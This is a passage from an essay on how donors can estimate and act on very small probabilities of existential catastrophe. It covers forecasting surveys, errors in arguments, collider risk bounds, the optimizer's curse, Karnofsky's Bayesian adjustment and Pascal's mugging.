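Neither answer is clearly closer to what people believe. In everyday life percentages usually describe things that may well happen, so someone who means "hardly any chance" may say 2%. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. But the list of rare events could mislead people too. When FRI removed the least likely items, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the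 page. They may have meant only that the risk was as low as the form allowed. The second survey also expressed the probabilities as odds instead of percentages, so we can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the format.

It matters whether the question format also influences trained forecasters, because people cite their numbers. An FRI employee, giving a personal view in the comments on the announcement, thought they were probably less affected, because most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed, but noted that a smaller effect could still be large. If the format moved the public's estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude, it could move superforecasters' estimates by three, which would turn 1% into one in 100,000.

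In September 2024 Karger said that FRI had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. He called the lack of evidence on how to ask about small probabilities "a gaping hole in research". His colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a larger experiment using questions with known answers, such as how many Americans die of insect stings in a year. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure this would hold up. When FRI published its summary of the tournament's accuracy, it still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

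Questions about insect stings avoid the shortage of cases, because official statistics give the true rate and nobody has to wait for three million forecasts to resolve. People can use these questions to learn what a one-in-a-million risk looks like, but the answers don't show whether the risk of extinction is about that size.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate a small probability from a theory instead of asking for opinions. The trouble then is that the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

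**P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).**

Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 10^-9, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds about 10^-9 to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

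Scientific arguments probably fail more often than one time in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff miscalculate drug doses 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the result. The literature on existential risk also contains calculation errors, such as those in Bostrom's multiplication and Sempere's conversion of the Rethink Priorities result.

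Besides calculation errors, the model may leave something out, or the theory behind it may be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

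One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could lower the probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues answer that when the stated figure is 10^-9, nearly every alternative is higher. They also apply their argument to itself. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the average is still 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 10^-7.

The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which they admit is the harder number to estimate. A mistake in a proof that something is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe given such a mistake were 10^-9 instead of 10^-3, the report's figure would hardly change. The formula shows that the calculation alone cannot establish a probability of 10^-9, but the thousandfold increase in the example comes from a number chosen by judgement.

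### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it could create a "killer strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also tried to calculate an upper limit on the risk, using the fact that the Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

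In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) examined whether these upper bounds were low enough. Dar and colleagues had put the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life below 2 × 10^-8 and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". With 6 billion people then alive, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Busza and colleagues derived several bounds from the survival of the Moon. In the first version of their paper, the weakest was about one in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they withdrew that language and refined the figure to one in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths.

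Kent stressed that these are upper bounds, not estimates. The true risk could be zero, and is zero if current physics is right. But an upper bound is reassuring by itself only if a risk that high would be acceptable. Dar and colleagues also wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs. At a risk of 2 × 10^-8 per run, the expected number of catastrophes over that period would be one, and the chance of destroying the Earth would be 63%.

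The rule of three applies here too. In a note from 2015, Kent explains that the figures from the Moon assume a strangelet rate at which one would expect a single disaster in the Moon's lifetime. At that rate the Moon had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against the rate. For 95% confidence the ceiling has to be three times higher. (He added the note because he had himself misstated one of the ceilings by a factor of two, in the published version as well.)

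All the ceilings depend on assumptions about how strangelets form, move and react, and neither group said how confident it was in them. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar's argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than 100,000 times the ceiling itself. Reasoning of this kind had at least one real flaw. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival can't count as evidence in the ordinary way, because even in a universe where planets often blow up, anyone asking the question would live on one that hadn't. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 10^-12 a year, but the collider had been running for five years by then.

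Kent calculated that a standard as strict as British policy on radioactive waste would require a risk below about 10^-15 a year, even without counting future generations. No single chain of reasoning can support such a number. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took the more useful approach of combining several arguments. They argued that black holes made there would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and stop harmlessly in matter, and that if both claims were false, dense stars would have shown the damage long ago. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. These three share some physics, so the chance that they all fail is higher than independence would imply. Their paper gave no probability. In a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review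 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^-40, which can only be the chance of disaster if the physics is right.

### From the size of a risk to a change in it

A donor needs to know how much a project reduces the risk, which is a smaller quantity than the risk itself and harder to observe. Allowing for a mistake in the calculation raises a baseline risk estimate of 10^-9, but it could move an estimated risk reduction of 10^-9 in either direction, because the project might reduce the risk by more than that, have no effect, or increase it.

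The obvious way to estimate the reduction is to estimate the risk with and without the project, and subtract. If each estimate is typically wrong by one percentage point, and the errors are independent, the difference is typically wrong by √2, or about 1.4, percentage points. That error is about 140 times as large as a true reduction of one basis point. Averaging would take (1.41 ÷ 0.005)², or about 80,000, independent pairs of estimates to bring the error down to half a basis point. During the tournament, the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell by half, or 300 basis points, in a few months, though nobody supposes the risk itself halved.

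If the same person estimates the risk with and without the project, most of the error cancels in the difference. Someone who puts the risk at 10% without the project and 9.99% with it may be badly wrong about the 10% but right about the difference. She must have estimated the project's effect first and subtracted it from 10% to get 9.99%, rather than finding the effect by comparing two separate estimates.

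There may be no clear baseline from which to measure a reduction in risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the baseline for asteroids is simple: the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. With AI, companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. Forecasters who give a probability of doom rarely say how much of this work they assume will happen anyway.

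What remains is to estimate the effect directly, by following the steps through which the project would prevent a catastrophe. Take a $1 million project to develop a cheap sensor for new pathogens, with invented numbers:

- The project produces a working sensor that nobody else would have made in time: 10%.
- If so, governments install it widely: 20%.
- If so, a pandemic that would kill everyone without early warning begins this century: 1%.
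- If so, the sensor's warning comes early enough to save humanity: 50%.

The product is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 10^-4, so $1 million buys an expected risk reduction of one basis point. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The estimate must also subtract any expected harm. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that the project spreads dangerous knowledge and raises the risk by ten percentage points, that adds 0.001 × 0.1 = 10^-4 to the expected risk, and the net expected benefit is zero.

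No number in the chain is smaller than one in 1,000, and there are past records for the first two steps, which are how often research projects of this type produce a working device and how often governments buy one. The third step is a forecast of the sort that the tournament collected, with the same problems, and if it is wrong by a factor of 1,000, so is the answer. There are no records for the last step. If each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product is typically uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction. If all four err in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 81. The estimate will also be too low if the chain leaves out other ways the project might help. Splitting the estimate into steps doesn't make it precise, but it lets critics identify which number they dispute.

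### Whether anyone should use such forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard forecasts of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a trusted theory, or showing a good record of personal judgement. Insurers have data on millions of past accidents, and astronomers have data on thousands of small asteroid impacts and know enough physics to extrapolate to large ones. For extinction from AI, there are no similar past events and there is no accepted theory. Because of how forecasts are scored, a good record on elections wouldn't reveal a tendency to overestimate the probability of rare disasters.

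Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published numbers are too high. People who believe that AI will change everything are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Among the tournament's participants, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor think a state can't restrict AI based on a guess, because it must be able to explain to its citizens why it limits their freedom. They prefer measures that would help even if the risk were negligible.

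Their argument is about public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. A donor who funds pathogen sensors restricts nobody's freedom and owes the public no such explanation. Their argument also counts against trusting any estimate, including a low one. One reader asked how, if the forecasts are so unreliable, they could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. They had explained in a note that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be right for legislation, but a donor with $1 million has to spend it on something. A donor who chooses bed nets because the risk is too uncertain is, in practice, treating the risk as small.

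Scott Alexander criticized the opposite mistake in *On Overconfidence*, a Slate Star Codex post. The Global Priorities Project had released an online calculator whose lowest option for the probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century was 0.01%. Some users were indignant that they couldn't enter one in a million.

Alexander replied by citing experiments with trivia questions. People who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times too often. He wrote that claiming that sort of confidence about AI means claiming that one could make a million similar predictions about the next century of technology and get at most one wrong. He also showed that a tiny estimate can easily be far too low because it overlooks one route to the outcome. If there is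 a 1% chance that genetic engineering produces people far cleverer than any alive today, and a 1% chance that they then build human-level AI within the century, that route alone has a probability of one in 10,000.

He allows that a probability of one in a million is sometimes right. Anyone can give that probability for a particular lottery ticket, because there is a model in which millions of tickets have equal chances. But they must then be equally sure of the model. He mentions bankers who gave their trading strategy a one in 10^135 chance of missing its targets in a given year. It missed them the next year, 2007, when the financial crisis began.

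The trivia questions had two possible answers, so a guess was right half the time. They may therefore exaggerate how wrong people are about events that are rare. Like Alexander's reply to Matthews, the argument is about the baseline risk, not the reduction. Someone who says that a $1,000 donation lowers the risk by less than one in a million may be dividing a plausible effect of the whole field by the money in it, which is the sort of model Alexander asks for.

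Although their conclusions differ, he, Narayanan and Kapoor all think that a probability given without reasons should not be trusted. By that standard, an estimate of one in 15 million for human extinction needs at least as much support as an estimate of 5%, and neither survey answer came with any.

### Calling a probability non-trivial

Someone who cannot show that a probability is 1% may still argue that it is not negligible and that the stakes are large enough to make it matter. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". His main example is the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell's reply to Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils, the idea that the risk of extinction is high now and will soon become very low. Yetter-Chappell argued that the idea need not be proven or even likely, because a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to make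 the expected stakes enormous.

Thorstad objects that anyone can play this game. One could propose a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas songs for ever, or a future under a torturer named Carol, and claim that these too deserve some non-trivial probability. He would put the first below 10^-100. Countless strong claims about the far future contradict each other, so most of them must have tiny probabilities, and in his view a claim starts there until somebody argues it up. The time of perils, in the form that gives the largest values, combines several claims:

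- The risk is now very high, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
- It will fall within a few centuries.
- It will fall by four or five orders of magnitude.
- It will then stay low for a million years or more.

He doesn't think it obvious that all this together deserves anything near 1%, or even 10^-15.

Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works, using 1% as an illustration, because Thorstad's paper had treated inconclusive arguments for the time of perils hypothesis as enough to dismiss it. He added that he had excluded cases where an equally credible opposite possibility cancels the first, and that he finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils.

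Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic, but Thorstad is right that logic alone doesn't determine the probability. Thorstad's low figures need support too. For the four claims together to have a probability of 10^-15, each would need, on average, a probability of about one in 5,600 given the ones before it. Someone who instead gives each claim a 20% probability, given the ones before it, gets 0.2^4, or about one in 600. That is higher than the one in 2,000 that was enough to double the value of a basis point on the earlier figures.

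Thorstad's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that defenders of longtermism multiply the value at stake by another small probability for each disputed claim, including claims about the time of perils, the size of future populations, and how to decide. Five more claims at 20% each would reduce one in 600 to about one in two million. The expected value could remain large after many such reductions if the future holds 10^52 lives, but only after very few if it holds 10^16 and the risk reduction is itself uncertain by a factor of 81.

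## How to act on an estimate that may be wrong by orders of magnitude

Someone with $1 million to spend still has to decide whether to fund a project, even if she can say only that it would lower existential risk by between 10^-17 and 10^-5. To decide by expected value, she needs the average of the possible reductions, weighted by probability. If Matthews's two numbers, 10^-17 and 10^-66, are equally likely, the average is 5 × 10^-18, half the larger number.

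### Averaging over orders of magnitude

If she finds every order of magnitude between 10^-17 and 10^-5 equally likely, the average is

**(10^-5 − 10^-17) ÷ ln(10^12) = 3.6 × 10^-7.**

The median reduction, which the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, is only 10^-11. For a donor who counts only people alive today, $1 million breaks even if it reduces the risk by 2.5 × 10^-8. The average is 14 times that threshold, while the median is 1/2,500 of it. Reducing the risk by one basis point would therefore cost about $280 million at the average and $10 trillion at the median.

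The top order of magnitude, from 10^-6 to 10^-5, has only a one in 12 chance of containing the true figure, but it contributes 90% of the average. Moving the ends of the range has very unequal effects:

- Lowering the bottom from 10^-17 to 10^-66 divides the average by five.
- Lowering the top from 10^-5 to 10^-6 divides it by nine.

The top of the range also has the least support. The donor probably had no evidence for 10^-5 and chose it because she couldn't rule it out. Her decision then depends mostly on how optimistic an estimate she is willing to consider.

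Checking a small sum against a large one, as described earlier, helps because it limits the top of the range. In the earlier example, $10 billion lowers existential risk by between 0.01 and 1 percentage points, so each $1 million lowers it by between 10^-8 and 10^-6 on average. If the two orders of magnitude in that range are equally likely, the mean is 2.1 × 10^-7 and the median is 10^-7. Both are above the break-even reduction, so the spending is worth its cost whichever one is used.

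A donor might prefer the geometric mean, which gives the optimistic end less influence and here equals the median. A reader of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in AI forecasts, asked whether any bet could justify setting odds that way, and it is hard to think of one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an event has a 10% or a 0.1% chance of happening. The event will happen about 5% of the time, so anyone who offers bets on it at the geometric mean of 1% will lose money on average. Expected value requires the ordinary average, even though that average depends heavily on the top of the range.

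### The optimizer's curse

Donors usually compare several projects and pick the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is likely to be too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero.

Suppose ten projects are equally good, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The best-looking project will typically look about 35 times as good as it is. With 100 projects, it will look about 320 times as good.

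If all the estimates are equally noisy, the project with the highest estimate will probably do less good than estimated, but it is still the best guess at which project does the most good. The ranking becomes unreliable when some estimates are much noisier than others. Researchers have measured the effect of bed nets in trials, while an estimate of an existential risk project's effect could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. In a long list containing both, existential risk projects would probably rank highest even if none of them were better than bed nets.

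Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) finds that informal judgements about what to fund also involve the uncertainty, possible bias and search for the best option that produce the optimizer's curse. So a donor can't avoid the curse by refusing to write numbers down. Estimates for better-studied causes can also be unreliable. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid.

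### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, proposed a remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticized people who multiply several rough guesses together and act on the product because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. By that reasoning, he wrote, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should walk on if their wild guess is that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

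He compared estimates to restaurant reviews. Most people would trust 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over three reviews averaging 5. A website that ranks beers adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's total, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under that rule, the restaurant with three perfect reviews would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

For charities, a prior takes the place of the imaginary reviews. A prior is what the donor believed about such projects before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the formula for the case where both the prior and the estimate's error follow a normal distribution, or bell curve:

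**adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance).**

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The result stays closer to the prior when the estimate is noisier.

Karnofsky applied the formula to Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises an enormous benefit in return for a little money. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the promised benefit is X with an error whose standard deviation is also X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A promise of 1 is then worth 0.5, a promise of 10 about 0.1, and a promise of a million about a millionth. Someone who instead multiplied the last promise by a 0.01% chance that the stranger is telling the truth would value it at 100. Karnofsky concluded that discounts like that 0.01% look cautious but can be far too small.

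The result depends on the error growing along with the promised value. If the error stayed at 10, the adjusted value would be X ÷ 101, so a larger promised value would always give a larger adjusted value.

Karnofsky did not want donors to run every estimate through the formula, because he thought intuition draws on more information than anyone can put into an explicit prior. He used the formula to defend habits such as looking for several unrelated lines of evidence and demanding more evidence before giving more. His own prior was sceptical. In his experience, the more GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

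### The adjustment in orders of magnitude

Estimates of risk reduction tend to be wrong by a factor, so the formula suits them better on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a project seems to lower existential risk for $50 million per basis point. A donor who believes in the time of perils might value a basis point at $50 trillion. To her, the project looks a million times as good as a malaria charity, which serves as the benchmark. She makes two assumptions:

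- Before seeing the estimate, she thought such projects were about as good as the benchmark, with a spread of one order of magnitude.
- The estimate is six orders of magnitude above the benchmark, and its error has a spread of three.

The variances are 1 and 9, so the adjusted estimate is (0 + 6 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 9) = 0.6 orders of magnitude. The median is therefore 10^0.6 times the benchmark, or about 4 times.

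Expected value is the mean, which is higher than the median. If the true value is one order of magnitude above the median, the gain is nine times the median, but if it is one order below, the loss is only 0.9 times the median. The remaining variance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 9) = 0.9, so the mean exceeds the median by a factor of e^(0.9 × (ln 10)² ÷ 2), or about 11. The project's expected value is therefore about 43 times the benchmark. Much of this comes from the prior, whose mean was 14 times the benchmark before the donor saw any estimate.

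The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. The estimate is always a million times the benchmark.

| Median of the prior | Spread of the prior | Error of the estimate | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.5 orders | 3 orders | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Benchmark | 1 order | 3 orders | 4 times | 43 times |
| Benchmark | 2 orders | 3 orders | 70 times | 110,000 times |
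| A hundredth of the benchmark | 1 order | 3 orders | 0.06 times | 0.7 times |
| Benchmark | 1 order | 1 order | 1,000 times | 3,800 times |

A donor who initially expects such projects to be a hundred times worse than malaria charities should still choose the malaria charity, despite the estimate. A donor whose prior has a spread of two orders of magnitude should be enthusiastic about the project. But under that wider prior, the average project is 40,000 times as good as the benchmark before any estimate is considered, which suggests that the prior assigns too much probability to extreme successes.

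David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, showed how much the spread in cost per life saved matters for ordinary charities. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the top 5% of charities. The typical charity then saves a life for $260 if the middle 95% of charities span one order of magnitude, and for $4,500 if they span four.

The prior's shape matters as well as its spread. Under a normal distribution, a result ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10^22 times less likely than an average one. Under a power law, results ten times better might be only 30 times rarer. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If it does, enormous impacts add little to the average. If it falls more slowly, they dominate the average and make it infinite. Toby Ord objected in the comments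 that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) suits cases like Pascal's mugging, though he agreed that donors should adjust their estimates.

### The reply on LessWrong

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a reply to Karnofsky funded by MIRI, Steven Kaas warned that adjusting an estimate may count the same scepticism twice. If the person who made the estimate already allowed for the rarity of great successes, a donor with the same prior should not adjust it again. Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended adjusting twice for the same reason. The warning still matters for estimates such as Sempere's 2% ceiling on the AI safety community's effect, which already includes some of his scepticism.

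Kaas mainly objected that Karnofsky's models reach their conclusion only by assuming in advance that very high returns are almost impossible. He cited Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, the chance that a charity is seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. Kaas is right that such a prior would have ruled out successes that have happened. A log-normal prior is less vulnerable to this objection, and Karnofsky said his results changed little when he used one. In the example above, though, a log-normal prior leaves the project well ahead of the benchmark.

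Kaas examined how sceptical someone would have to be to reject existential risk work, treating an estimate as either right or worthless. Anna Salamon had estimated in a conference talk that research on AI risk saves eight existing lives per dollar in expectation. If malaria charities save a life for $5,000, the research is the better choice as long as her estimate has more than a one in 40,000 chance of being right. But eight lives per dollar implies a price of $100,000 per basis point, a thousandth of Zhang's $100 million. At Zhang's price, the research saves a life for $125, and the estimate needs more than a one in 40 chance of being right. A reasonable person could doubt that the chance is that high, so someone who counts only people alive today could reasonably choose the malaria charities.

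Karnofsky also based his prior on experience. He wrote that many actions have looked enormously valuable in rough calculations, but few turned out to be. Kaas answered that a few failures are weak evidence against a project said to have only a 10% chance of success. Indeed, five such projects would all fail 59% of the time even if every estimate were accurate. A long record of failures would be stronger evidence, but neither writer compiled one.

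Kaas and Karnofsky agreed that evidence can overcome a very low prior. Kaas gave the example of running into an acquaintance in a foreign country. The odds against meeting that person may be billions to one, yet a good look is enough to be nearly certain who it is. Karnofsky gave the example of hearing which number someone had drawn at random from 10^100 possibilities. In both cases the evidence would be very unlikely if the claim were false. A favourable cost-effectiveness calculation is much weaker evidence, because people can easily produce one for a project that does nothing.

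The debate then moved to what the prior should describe. Shulman pointed out that if no charity can be immensely effective, it seems that nobody can protect a large future, and humanity is doomed. Karnofsky answered that extinction may be unlikely anyway, or that many ordinary actions together may prevent it. Nick Beckstead suggested counting all the indirect effects of saving a life, such as faster development and lower existential risk. If ordinary charity also shapes the far future, existential risk projects lose much of their apparent advantage over it.

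Kaas tried to estimate the indirect benefit of saving lives through faster settlement of space. He supposed that a poor country of 100 million people brings settlement forward by one month, so each person brings it forward by 1/1.2 billion of a year. By one model he cited, a year's delay is about as bad as a one in 6 billion chance of extinction. The 200 lives that a malaria charity saves with $1 million would then add a benefit equivalent to reducing extinction risk by about 3 × 10^-17. This counts only the effect on speed. If saving lives also makes societies more stable, the effect on existential risk could be much larger, but nobody has measured it.

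Karnofsky and Kaas disagreed less than the title of Kaas's post suggests. Karnofsky wrote that he agreed with the post and always had. He said his argument defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and has no strong case that it can make a difference, and Kaas did not defend such charities. The adjustment therefore can't settle whether existential risk work in general is worth funding, but it gives a good reason to fund projects with solid evidence over projects with larger but less reliable estimates.

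GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that donors should hesitate more to act on a shaky probability than on a well-grounded one, even after they have adjusted it. Expected value supports this when the donor can wait, because further research is more likely to change a shaky probability. If she has to decide now, and her adjustment already reflects everything she knows, expected value gives her no reason to discount the probability again.

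### When a project may raise the risk

Everything above assumes that the project lowers existential risk by some amount, however small. Suppose instead that a $1 million project lowers the risk by 10^-7 if it works as intended, but has a probability q of raising it by r times as much. The expected reduction is

**10^-7 × (1 − q − r × q).**

A donor who counts only people alive today needs this to be at least 2.5 × 10^-8, so q can be at most 0.75 ÷ (1 + r).

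| If the project does harm, it raises the risk by | Highest acceptable chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 10^-7 | 37.5% |
| 10^-6 | 6.8% |
| 10^-5 | 0.74% |
| 10^-4 (one basis point) | 0.075% |

If a project has a 60% chance of reducing existential risk by 10^-7 and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected reduction is 2 × 10^-8, so the donor should buy bed nets instead. If the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit, even a small chance of harm can be enough to reject the project.

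Shulman suggested to Kaas a model that separates the direction of a charity's effect from its size. One variable, which can be negative, describes whether the charity helps or harms. Another, always positive and sometimes very large, describes the scale of its effect. If the two are independent, the expected effect is the product of their averages. It is therefore zero at any scale if the direction averages zero, but a tenth of the average scale if the direction averages 0.1.

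The size of a project's effect and the chance that it helps rather than harms may not be independent. Work on a dangerous technology could have the largest effects and also be the least certain to help. In the range from 10^-17 to 10^-5, effects in the top order of magnitude supplied 90% of the average. If projects with effects that large were as likely to do harm as good, that 90% would cancel out, even if every smaller project helped.

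A commenter under Kaas's post added that people cause the risk from AI, so funding one group of those people can increase it. A donor who learns about a charity mainly from the charity itself will hear more reasons why it helps than why it harms, so adding them up won't help her much in judging whether it lowers or raises the risk. Those reasons are still evidence, as someone replied, but she should also consult people who think the charity is dangerous. Karnofsky had argued that MIRI's approach to AI was unnecessarily dangerous.

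The value of survival could also be negative, if the future contains more suffering than happiness. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may be partly or completely ignorant about this, and finds that under a strong form of such ignorance, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. If the only possibilities were a good future and an equally bad one, a 55% chance of the good one would leave 55% − 45% = 10% of the value, so a basis point otherwise worth $50 trillion would be worth $5 trillion. The expected value is close to zero only if the odds are almost exactly even, though complete ignorance might seem to imply such odds. The 800,000 existing lives that a basis point saves would still count.

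### Errors of a percentage point

A 2024 survey of effective altruists asked whether they would rather prevent the loss of 1,000 years of healthy life for certain or take a 1.5% chance of preventing the loss of 100,000. The gamble has an expected value of 1,500 years. *Probabilities might be off by one percentage point* calls the question absurd, because nobody could know that the chance was 1.5%. The paper's rule of thumb is that most real-world probabilities could be wrong by about a percentage point, so the gamble might be worth anywhere from 500 to 2,500 years.

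Readers objected that people use far smaller probabilities reliably, such as the chance of winning a lottery. The author answered that those come from known frequencies, while the survey's number would have to come from an imperfect model, but conceded that errors of equal size in both directions leave the expected value at 1,500 years. Another reader thought such estimates would usually be too high and would cut this one by more than half, which would make the certain option better.

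For a project meant to lower existential risk by 10^-7, an error of one percentage point is 100,000 times the size of the effect. If the project were equally likely to turn out one point better or one point worse than estimated, the errors would cancel and the expected reduction would still be 10^-7. But if the worse outcome were more likely by only 0.001 percentage points, a difference too small for anyone to judge, the expected reduction would be zero. However, a $1 million project is very unlikely to change the risk by a whole point in either direction, and errors that large are usually in the estimate of the baseline risk rather than the reduction.

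Symmetric errors don't always cancel, however. Ord pointed out in his comments on Karnofsky's post that a person who scores 150 on an intelligence test should expect a lower score on the next one, because scores that high are rare and luck often contributes to them. The test is as likely to overstate a person's ability as to understate it, but a score of 150 is more likely to be too high than too low. For the same reason, an estimate that stands out from a hundred others is probably too high, even if the method behind it has no bias.

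## Whether very small probabilities should be ignored

After correcting an estimate for noise, bias and possible harm, a donor may still find that nearly all of a project's expected value comes from a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Someone who goes by expected value has to pay for that chance. Many people think a sensible person would refuse once the chance is small enough, and philosophers have mostly debated this using a puzzle called Pascal's mugging.

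### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the puzzle in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write out. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But on the theory of probability that Yudkowsky was examining, a claim starts out less likely the longer its shortest description is, and "3^^^^3" is short. The number of people threatened can therefore grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, and that he had no satisfactory solution.

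Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a bribe and used smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In exchange, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

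Pascal had a good reply earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger was offering only money. He gave the mugger perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of paying back ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of paying back 2,000 times. If the chance always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise could be large enough to justify handing over the wallet. Pascal loses because he then agrees to a single probability for any promise, "however extravagantly generous". Karnofsky's adjustment for noisy estimates blocks the mugger's argument at that step.

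Another reply is that paying the mugger might just as easily cause a disaster, so the possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky thought this worked against Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God for the chance of an infinite reward, because there are many possible gods and infinities are all alike. But when the payoffs are finite, the reply works only if they cancel exactly. If people keep their word even slightly more often than they do the opposite, that difference multiplied by 10^18 can still be enough to justify paying.

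People sometimes defend maximizing expected value by arguing that over many similar gambles, the average gain is almost certain to be close to the expected gain. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, objects that this depends on which gambles come up. Someone who paid a million muggers at Bostrom's odds of one in 10 quadrillion would still have only a one in 10 billion chance of ever receiving a reward. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that if people thought of each choice as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse would want to maximize expected value every time. A lifetime of choices may be enough to even out odds of one in 100, but not odds of one in 10 quadrillion.

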